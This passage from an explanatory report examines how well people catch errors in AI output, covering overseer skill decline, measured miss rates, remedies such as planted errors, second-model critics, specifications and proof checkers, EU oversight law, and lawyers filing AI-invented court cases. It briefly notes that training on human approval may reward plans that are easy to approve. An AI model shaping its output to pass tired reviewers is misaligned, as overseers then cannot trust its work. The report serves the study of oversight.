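| Asked questions first, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
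| Got the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been better learners anyway. The experiment lasted only about an hour, so it doesn't show whether participants would have caught up after a month of using Trio. They also had less reason to learn the library than if their jobs had required it. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to have a larger effect, because agents leave people even less to do.

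Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. They analysed results from 124 people who had to put six objects in the right order, first alone, then in some cases with optional AI help, and finally alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object but lost the person points. People who spent more of their time thinking before they asked for help improved more. After accounting for this thinking time, they found no association between the number of requests and improvement.

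Comparing the randomly assigned groups in this experiment provides weaker evidence. People with cheap access to help improved less than people with no access, but the difference could easily be due to chance. All groups were about equally accurate in the final round, though the cheap-access group took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than the no-access group.

Most of the 13 junior programmers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning through AI tends to be shallower. Some had adopted their own rules, such as never using a function unless they understood the reason for it. But Okumura's group cites a retrospective study in which using AI in early training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies.

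### Does oversight weaken the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, messages and actions faster than its user can follow, so the user increasingly just approves requests. People who mostly approve have fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider other explanations, so they become less able to do so. Those who learn a task through an agent may never gain the knowledge to take over from it.

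They also warn that training on human approval could make this worse, because tired or less skilled reviewers approve more bad work and so reward confident, simple plans that are easy to approve.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a web page is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt.

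The slogan in Mitchell and colleagues' position paper goes further than their evidence. They draw on developers' accounts of losing concentration and on a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither measures whether people miss more of an agent's errors after months of reviewing its work. How someone reviews probably matters a great deal. A doctor who works out each dose from the chart before reading the draft is still practising a skill that a doctor who only approves finished letters is not.

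Another reply is that losing some old skills is acceptable if people learn new ones. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that doctors trained in keyhole surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they could handle many of those complications without open surgery. Checking AI may also be a skill that people can learn directly. *Framing, Judging, Steering* (2026) describes a teaching system in which students look for real problems in an AI's output and receive a separate grade for doing so.

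The surgical comparison works when a new method also deals with the old method's failures. If software reliably compares every dose with the chart, doctors may no longer need that skill. But they still need medical knowledge to judge the choice of drug, however well they understand language models. A hospital can let a skill decline if losing it wouldn't leave more errors undetected.

### Why an old miss rate may be wrong

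Suppose a hospital tests its doctors before it introduces a model and finds that they miss 20% of errors. A year later, they miss 35%, but nobody has repeated the test. The hospital has also switched from a model that is wrong in 10% of letters to one that is wrong in 6%. Using the old miss rate, the hospital expects 12 errors to escape in every 1,000 letters, but 21 do. Before these changes, 20 escaped, so the rise in the miss rate has cancelled the whole benefit of the better model.

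The miss rate could also fall as doctors learn which mistakes the model tends to make. No one can predict from the studies so far whether the rate will rise or fall, or by how much, so the hospital has to measure it again.

Good results with AI can't replace that test. Wu and colleagues found that people performed better with help than they later did alone. Similarly, Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that records of AI use show which tasks people complete, but not whether they are getting better at doing those tasks alone.

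Measuring doctors' performance without AI only after they have started using it can also be misleading. In the Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before they had AI. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of examinations without AI and 25.3% with it. Comparing only the two later figures would suggest that AI improved detection, although both were below the original rate. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have overestimated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison group had also become used to working with it.

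To find out why doctors are missing more errors, the hospital could plant errors in the ordinary letters they check and also give them an announced test with similar errors and plenty of time. If they do worse than they did a year ago, but only in ordinary work, they are probably paying less attention or have less time. If they also do worse on the announced test, they have probably lost some skill.

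Small changes in the miss rate are hard to detect. The hospital would need about 140 planted errors in each year's test to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 35%, and about 1,100 to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25%.

Hospitals need a separate miss rate for new doctors, because the average can change even if nobody gets worse. Suppose the current doctors miss 20% of errors, and new ones who learned with AI miss 40%. If new doctors replace a tenth of the staff each year, the hospital's miss rate will reach 28% after five years.

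## Tools and procedures that help errors get caught

If a hospital's doctors miss more errors than they used to, it can retrain them, change how they review each letter, or give part of the checking to a second model or an ordinary program. Researchers have tested versions of all these remedies, although some of the tests used students or other models as reviewers.

### Making reviewers commit to an answer

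Psychologists use the term *cognitive forcing* for steps that interrupt quick acceptance. The best-known step is for the checker to make their own judgment before seeing the draft. A doctor would read the chart and write down the dose before opening the draft letter. This takes much of the time the draft saves.

The results for cognitive forcing are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that it has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, in experiments with one-off decisions. But three forms of it failed in a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and judging first didn't help the doctors in the heart-sound trial either. Ghanem predicts that reviewers who record their own judgment first will share fewer of the model's errors, but the support for this is still indirect.

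Having reviewers answer first helps little if they can't tell when to keep their answer. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings were deliberately wrong. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%). A hospital that asks doctors to judge first could also require them to reopen the chart whenever the letter differs from their judgment.

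An easier step is to make people write down why they accept or reject a suggestion. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested this in *Think Before You Accept* with 129 students who had each drafted a short research proposal. GPT-4.1 gave every student eight suggestions for revising the proposal, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion recommended a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Half the students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, and the other half also had to give a reason.

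| | Decision only | Decision with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Both groups saw a notice that AI content can include mistakes, but the notice wasn't enough on its own. The students who gave reasons accepted at least as many sound suggestions as the other students, so they hadn't just become more suspicious. The share of accepted suggestions that were sound rose from 55% to 68%, as calculated with the odds formula.

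Many of the reasons were thin. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", and some rejected every flawed one with the same three words, "Not really necessary". A doctor with 60 letters to approve might soon type the same few words under each. Among students who didn't accept everything, the typical time for all eight decisions rose from two minutes to five, so slowing down may have helped as much as writing reasons did. The experiment also took place in a single class, and the students saw far more errors than most reviewers do.

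### Planted errors with feedback

Many airports routinely plant fake threats for screeners to find. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. This system, called *threat image projection*, makes threats appear more often and gives screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who catch too few planted threats must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

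The planted threats have to look real, because screeners who learn to spot the fakes can score well without getting better at finding real weapons. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 images with planted threats from one European airport, where screeners caught 88% of such threats on average. After correcting for the mix of images in the sample, the researchers estimated that 34% had a visible flaw or an implausible scenario. The share was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats in bags. In some images, the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay where no attacker would hide it.

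There is less evidence that planting errors helps people find the real ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not improve detection over having each case screened twice. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes people's tendency to miss rare targets as particularly stubborn. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, feedback made people even less willing to report rare targets. But feedback on planted errors might work better, since it shows people what they missed.

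Lijo's search calculation suggests that planting errors is worthwhile when reviewers check too little, either because they trust the model too much or because they lose little when an error escapes. It can waste time when they already check enough. Suppose a hospital's model is wrong in 1% of letters and a doctor checks each letter for 0.8 minutes, which is the best use of the doctor's time. If the hospital plants enough errors to bring the total to 5%, a doctor who treats all errors as equally serious would check each letter for 8.9 minutes. The number of real errors that escape would fall from 8.5 to 1.7 per 1,000 letters. But the extra checking would take about eight minutes per letter, and the reduction in escaped errors would save only four.

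The hospital also needs a reliable way to remove the planted errors, because a planted wrong dose could reach a patient, whereas the planted gun at an airport is only an image on a screen.

### Sources and highlights

A source or a highlight shows the doctor where to look, though the doctor still has to make the same judgment. In Lijo's calculation, halving the time it takes to find an error also halved the number of errors that went uncaught.

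*AI Watchdog* summarises five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A link to the right line of the chart would meet that condition, but a link to the whole chart might not. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when the model listed its sources, even though it didn't explain how the sources supported the answer.

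Highlights can also point to what a draft leaves out. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes a field experiment at Accenture, where business researchers used a tool that marked possible errors and omissions in a model's text. They became more accurate without taking significantly longer. But people may stop looking at whatever isn't highlighted, as some breast X-ray readers seem to have done when a tool left a cancer unmarked. A hospital that introduces highlights should therefore measure how often doctors miss errors that the tool doesn't highlight.

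### Splitting a claim into small checks

A reviewer who can't follow a whole argument may still be able to check parts of it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when such partial checks are enough to accept the conclusion. They borrow the idea of an *interactive proof* from computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover without having to trust it. Only a passed check counts as evidence, no matter how convincing the model's explanation is. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers.

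The main example is checking a model's answer that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that Lee's two sessions don't overlap, and then picks one at random. The model points to the relevant entries, and the organiser compares them with the original records. One failed check is enough to reject the schedule.

Suppose there are 100 requirements and the organiser carries out each check correctly with a probability of at least *c*. If the schedule breaks even one requirement, then:

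chance that it passes *n* checks ≤ (1 − *c*/100)^*n*

Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of accepting a false claim stays below a limit the person chooses in advance, even if the model adapts its answers to mislead the person. They also prove that, if the person has time for enough checks, the chance of accepting a true claim is at least the probability that the model answers adequately times the probability that the person checks correctly, multiplied across all the checks.

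More checks make a false claim less likely to get through, but they also make it more likely that a slip will cause a true claim to be rejected. With *c* at 90% and a 5% limit on false acceptance, the organiser needs 332 passed checks. Even if the model always answers adequately, the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule is then 0.9 to the power 332, which is practically zero. To raise that guaranteed chance to 90%, the organiser would need about 300 checks and a slip rate of no more than about 1 in 2,800.

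For a list this short, checking every requirement twice would be better. That takes 200 checks, and at the same *c* both passes would miss a broken requirement at most 1% of the time. Random checks are more useful when one mistake shows up in many places. If the schedule broke ten requirements instead of one, 32 passed checks would be enough.

Random checks are better suited to multiplying two matrices, or large tables of numbers. A quick random test exposes any wrong product at least half the time, wherever the mistake is. Zhang and colleagues compared five such tests with one full recalculation that took the same total effort. They aimed to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a correct one at least 90% of the time.

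| Review | Accepts a wrong product, at most | Accepts a correct product, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full recalculation | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the random tests meet both targets, but these figures depend on assumptions about how hard each task is for a person. If the full recalculation were half as demanding as Zhang and colleagues assumed, it would meet both targets too.

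Both guarantees depend on the error rates of human checkers, which nobody has measured in this kind of review. An average wouldn't be enough, because *c* has to hold at every step, including when the person is tired or the model presents correct records confusingly. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

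Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, without the prescribed checks. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong first answers and 67% of its right ones. On a harder set, it accepted 32% of the wrong ones and 25% of the right ones, which suggests that asking questions helps little when the questioner can't judge the replies.

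The method also needs a claim that is definitely true or false and a complete list of what to check. For a hospital letter, that list has to come from the chart, because the draft may have left something out.

### A second model as critic

A second model can read every draft and pass its criticisms to the reviewer, who then decides which ones are right. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested how many errors such critics find by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers and giving the papers to general models and two commercial review tools. Litvak made some of the errors by changing the text and others by deleting something important.

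The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the improvement came from combining different systems.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the statements about whether the researchers registered their plans in advance and reported everything they measured. No system pointed out that the statements were missing, though without them readers can't rule out that the researchers reported only the results that suited them.

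Litvak found the systems surprisingly uncorrelated, but they were far from independent. If they had been independent, the chance that all 11 systems in the results would miss a given error would be the product of their miss rates, or about one in 6,500. The observed rate of seven in 100 is hundreds of times higher. Some of the 11 were the same model with different settings, which explains part of the overlap.

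Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and most of them had nothing to do with the planted errors. Some may have pointed to real problems in the original papers, but somebody would have to check. Litvak also used a model to match comments to errors and only spot-checked the results.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on false alarms. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI systems. Between 14% and 18% of the AI systems' criticisms were wrong or unclear, compared with 8% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer and 21% for its lowest-rated one.

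The AI systems were still useful. About 26% of their criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made, and 82% of those were correct. But three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the points that human reviewers did, so they couldn't replace the human reviewers.

The AI reviewers' criticisms also overlapped more than people's did. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from two different AI systems, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3% for pairs from two people. Some of this gap may come from the study's design, which limited each AI system to five points, while people made about nine on average. Short lists of the most serious problems are more likely to match.

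Neither study tested whether reviewers catch more errors when they have a critic's comments. Suppose the hospital's critic checks 1,000 letters and flags 70 of the 100 wrong ones and 90 of the 900 correct ones. If the doctors read only the 160 flagged letters and fix every error in them, they miss 30 errors, compared with 20 when they read every letter without a critic. If they still read every letter with the same care, the result depends on how many of those 20 errors the critic catches. Six errors remain if it catches 70% of them, and all 20 remain if it catches none.

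### Why models share blind spots

Using a critic from another company doesn't guarantee independent errors, because models from different companies have learned from much of the same material and can make the same mistakes. If a security flaw is common in public code, a model trained on that code may write the flaw, and another trained on the same code may miss it. Ghanem lists other things that models can share, including an underlying model, training methods, and the tools and instructions that people give them.

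Ghanem reports two measurements of the problem. In 2025, Goel and colleagues found that models make more similar errors as they become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. In 2026, Nogueira and colleagues had 12 models write programs for the same problems. A majority vote among five programs from different models gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the models' errors had been independent.

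So a more capable critic may find more errors overall but fewer of the ones the first model tends to make. The hospital has to test the two models together, and again whenever it updates either one.

### Checking against a written specification

Two models can also miss the same error because neither has anything to compare the draft with. Zietsman (2026) tested this with short programs that each contained one planted error. Models reviewed the code without a description of what it should do. Separately, an ordinary program ran the code against an *executable specification*, a set of example inputs with their correct results.

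With textbook errors, Claude found all five, and so did checking against the specification. The models did worse when they needed to know a rule from a particular industry to spot the error. The table shows how many times out of five each model found the error.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the day in gas trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
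| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship identification numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The specification revealed all five errors. In the fuel example, the code swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude missed this every time and confidently described the swapped figures as the official rules. All four models missed the medical error, in which the code allowed the external cause of an injury as the main diagnosis.

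The comparison is biased toward the specification because its examples targeted the planted errors, and a real specification might not include the right example. The experiments were also small, and two of the four reviewers came from the same model family. Even so, they show that a written rule can catch an error that several models all miss.

*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) presents a procedure called *LLM-Modulo*, in which a language model proposes a plan and separate programs test it for problems such as impossible steps or scheduling conflicts. If the plan fails, the programs report what is wrong and the model tries again. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, GPT-4 solved 82% of the Blocks World problems, compared with about a third in a single attempt.

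If the testing program never accepts a wrong plan, *f* in the odds formula is zero, and every accepted plan is correct no matter how weak the model is. A weaker model only leaves more problems unsolved. When the names in Blocks World were disguised, the procedure solved only about 10% of the problems, but the plans it accepted were still correct.

Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the cycle of proposing and testing plans, partly to save time and partly to avoid the Clever Hans effect. Before the cycle starts, an expert approves the description of what each action requires and does, once for each subject area, and the user fills in anything missing from each request. If the expert approves a wrong description, the testing programs will accept every plan that relies on the mistake.

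### Proof checkers and the wrong statement

A *proof checker* such as Lean does the same for mathematics. Someone writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. It checks the last of 10,000 steps as strictly as the first, and confident wording has no effect on it. Readers still have to trust the program and the computer, but catching an invalid step no longer depends on how closely they read the proof.

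People still have to read the statement, because the program can't check whether it means what they think it means. Zhang and colleagues point out that checking a formal object doesn't show that it faithfully represents the original claim.

Readers of the 2026 computer-checked proof of the Jacobian counterexample can skip the proof, but they have to confirm that the formal statement describes the right kind of map and the right condition on its determinant. If the statement had considered only real numbers and required the determinant never to be zero, instead of requiring it to be constant, a proof checker would still have accepted a valid counterexample. Sergey Pinchuk found a counterexample to that version in 1994, but the Jacobian conjecture itself stayed open for another 32 years.

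Engineers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. Ghanem notes that the proof relies on assumptions about the hardware, the start-up code and the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions. A program that follows its specification perfectly can also do harm if the specification permits it. Ghanem therefore wants the people responsible for a system's requirements to review the specification themselves and test it with cases where they already know what should happen.

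### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it can change | What the person still has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first or giving reasons | Lowers the miss rate | The whole judgment |
| Planted errors with feedback | Lowers the miss rate of people who check too little | The whole judgment |
| Sources and highlights | Lowers the miss rate by making checks quicker | Anything the tool doesn't mark |
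| Small random checks | Moves work to listing the requirements | The list and each comparison |
| A second model as critic | Reduces the overlap of errors if its blind spots differ | Which criticisms to accept |
| Specifications and proof checkers | Move work to the specification | Whether the specification is right |

The hospital's doctors originally missed 5% of the errors in routine letters and 35% of those in complicated ones, so 32 errors escaped in every 1,000 letters. Halving both miss rates would reduce this to 16. Moving the doctors' time from routine letters to complicated ones until they missed 20% of errors in each would remove only the overlap, and would reduce the number to 20.

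Suppose half of the errors in each kind of letter are wrong doses, and a program compares every dose with the chart. If it catches every wrong dose, the doctors no longer have to check doses, and 16 errors escape. But suppose the programmer had it compare the amount and forgot how often the patient should take the drug. If ten of the 50 dose errors are wrong frequencies, all ten escape because the doctors have stopped checking doses, and the total rises to 26. Without the program, the doctors would have caught about seven of those ten. The hospital should therefore test the program on wrong amounts, wrong frequencies and missing drugs before it tells the doctors to stop checking doses.

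## Laws and professional rules that rely on human review

Many laws and professional rules require a particular person to catch errors, and often the same person is accountable for any that get through. For example, a doctor usually still signs the letter even if the hospital has a program that compares every dose with the chart. These laws and rules seldom require anyone to measure how many errors that person catches.

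### Human oversight in European law

The EU's AI Act, a law passed in 2024, makes its heaviest demands on *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or AI in certain medical devices. Article 14 deals with human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the *provider*, which develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must also enable the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

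1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
2. "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output (automation bias)
3. interpret its output correctly
4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

A doctor could meet all of these conditions for good review and still miss most wrong doses. Awareness of automation bias is particularly weak protection. In Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec's experiment, students accepted many flawed suggestions despite a notice that AI can make mistakes. Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate. A regulator could argue that people who miss most errors aren't overseeing a system "effectively", but would need measurements to prove it.

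The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose each of them accepts 10% of false matches. If their errors were independent, only 1% would get past both. But if half of the false matches are close lookalikes, and each person accepts 18% of those and 2% of the easier ones, about 1.6% will get past both. The second check still helps a great deal, but less than it would if the errors were independent. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum uses.

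None of this applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect for the first high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July, partly because the technical standards were late. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Most systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

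The same regulation relaxed a rule on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. Now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

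Because of the word "solely", a bank can argue that its refusals are not solely automated if an employee approves them, even if that employee approves every refusal the software suggests. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidelines that require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice also ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

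Knowing what share of the software's errors an employee misses would help to determine whether the oversight is meaningful. How often the employee overrules the software is a poorer guide, because an employee who never overrules it may be inattentive or working with software that is nearly always right.

### Court filings with invented cases

Lawyers have worked under a similar duty for much longer. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The rule applies whether a person or a language model wrote the draft.

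The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for their research, and their filing cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such incidents, records that the claimant's lawyers stood by the decisions when the airline's lawyers and the court questioned them. They submitted what they said were copies, but ChatGPT had written those too. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented decision.

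Finding an invented case takes neither legal skill nor much time. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free tool that looks up a citation among more than 18 million. Other mistakes take much more work to find:

| Mistake in the filing | How a lawyer can find it |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Look up the citation |
| The case exists but doesn't support the point | Read the case carefully |
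| A later court overturned the case | Use a service that tracks later decisions |
| The argument concedes too much or omits a strong point | Know the client and the dispute |

Some courts have started to specify these duties. One US state changed its rules in 2026 to require verification that the authorities cited in filings "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A lawyer can't safely leave this check to another AI product. In a 2025 study cited in the same article, specialised legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of questions, although newer tools may do better.

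Looking up a citation is easy, so the lawyers who filed invented cases probably didn't do it. An invented citation has the usual party names, court and year, so lawyers see nothing suspicious that would lead them to look it up. The lawyers in *Mata* also had limited access to federal cases through their research subscription. The copies they produced came from the same program that had invented the cases, so comparing the citations with the copies could not reveal the error.

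Some people may not realise that they are reviewing a model's draft. In 2026, a senior prosecutor in England cited an imaginary case to the High Court. According to the Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), the citation came from an AI answer that appeared during a web search.

Courts have mostly punished whoever was responsible for the filing:

- A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).
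- A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs after fictitious citations in three filings, and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).
- New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal in a murder case contained police testimony that ChatGPT had made up (The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*).

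Courts don't always penalize the firm along with the lawyer. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI and filed fabricated quotations from real cases. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, so the court spared it and ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself. When he learned the quotations were false, he had removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place.

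### Why the database can't give a miss rate

By 23 November 2026, Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases of hallucinations in legal filings worldwide (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Hicks notes that most involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. A separate British tracker listed 100 suspected or confirmed cases by October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

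Calculating a miss rate requires knowing how many drafts with invented cases lawyers received and how many of those they filed. The database contains neither number. It omits errors that lawyers removed before filing and errors that nobody noticed in court. It mainly lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, so each entry is an error that one reviewer missed and another caught only after filing.

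The database doesn't show whether lawyers missed invented cases in half of the drafts that contained them or in only 1%. Suppose courts notice half of the filings with invented cases, so that the 800 recorded cases involving lawyers stand for 1,600 filings. Lawyers then missed half if models had put invented cases into 3,200 drafts, and 1% if models had put them into 160,000.

Trends are hard to interpret too. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November. He largely credits better models and tools. That seems likely for invented cases, but a fall in the count could also mean that courts are noticing fewer of the errors. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts this as a formula. If *V* is the number of documents, *p* the chance that a document contains an error and *d* the chance that a reviewer detects it,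 then:

errors observed = *V* × *p* × *d*

errors not observed = *V* × *p* × (1 − *d*)

Between the first and third quarters, the observed number fell by 19%. A 19% fall in either *p* or *d* alone would explain this. If models now make up fewer cases but more often cite real ones for points they don't support, courts will notice a smaller share of the errors, because somebody has to read the cited case to find that kind of error. Hicks describes a test of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes made mistakes that look like ordinary legal writing, such as relying on decisions that courts had set aside.

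Charlotin thinks there are relatively few cases. He may be right, given how many documents courts receive, but the count isn't enough to confirm it.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee the software governments use. Some restrict decisions made without a person, some state that officials may overrule the software, and some require the person's involvement to be meaningful.

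Green argues that all of these policies wrongly assume people can provide the oversight required of them. Research suggests that people mostly can't, because they defer to wrong advice, override correct advice and can't reliably judge how good the software is. The policies also do harm, because an agency can adopt software that is too inaccurate or unfair to use on its own and defend it by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, even though this oversight doesn't fix the software's flaws.

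As a remedy, Green proposes that institutions carry the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one in the decision at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency plans. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only with democratic approval.

Many of the experiments on language models support Green's doubts. In the heart-sound trial, for example, participants accepted about 42% of the AI's answers when every answer was wrong. But people's ability to catch errors varies so much between tasks that a general claim that they can't goes too far. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, people caught many unsafe household instructions that Sonnet accepted. Green's proposal doesn't depend on the general claim, because it requires evidence about each use.

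Limited time is another reason to ask for that evidence. Naito points out that review can be thorough only if reviewers have enough time to give every document the time it needs. Suppose a doctor has three hours for 60 letters, or three minutes each. In Lijo's example, where a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find a given error, a doctor who concentrates for the full three minutes will miss 55% of errors. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, the best checking time is 12.3 minutes per letter. At that rate, 60 letters would take more than 12 hours, and a rule requiring the doctor to review every letter doesn't provide that time.

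Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where a promotion reduces the hours an examiner gets for each application. Promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid.

The shortage can get worse wherever anyone may submit documents, as in courts and patent offices. If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers lets them keep up for only 2.6 more years. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much work enters review, using features that anyone can count, such as pages and references. The model is theoretical, its growth rates are assumptions, and it doesn't fit the hospital well because the number of patients limits the number of letters.

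Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to repeat its tests whenever it changed the software, because a miss rate may not hold for a new model. Small organisations may not be able to afford this. An agency should also compare the results with what its officials achieve without the software, since they make mistakes too.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when oversight fails, the blame often falls on the person closest to the accident, even if that person had little control over what happened. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

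One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They made serious mistakes, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic. Public accounts focused on those mistakes, but automation had also left the pilots with little practice at flying this way, as Bainbridge had predicted.

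The doctor with three minutes per letter is in a similar position. The hospital chose the model and set the number of letters, but the doctor signs them. The idea fits the lawyers in *Mata* less well, because they could have looked up the cases before filing and nobody forced them to defend the invented ones. It would better fit a junior lawyer whose firm allowed one evening to check a long filing that a partner had drafted with AI.

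### Replies in defence of human review

The simplest reply is that somebody has to be accountable. A court can't fine a language model or take away its licence, and a patient who received the wrong dose needs to know whom to complain to. If everyone involved can blame somebody else, nobody may have a reason to fix the problem. But the person held accountable could be the manager who decides how many letters each doctor gets, rather than the reviewer.

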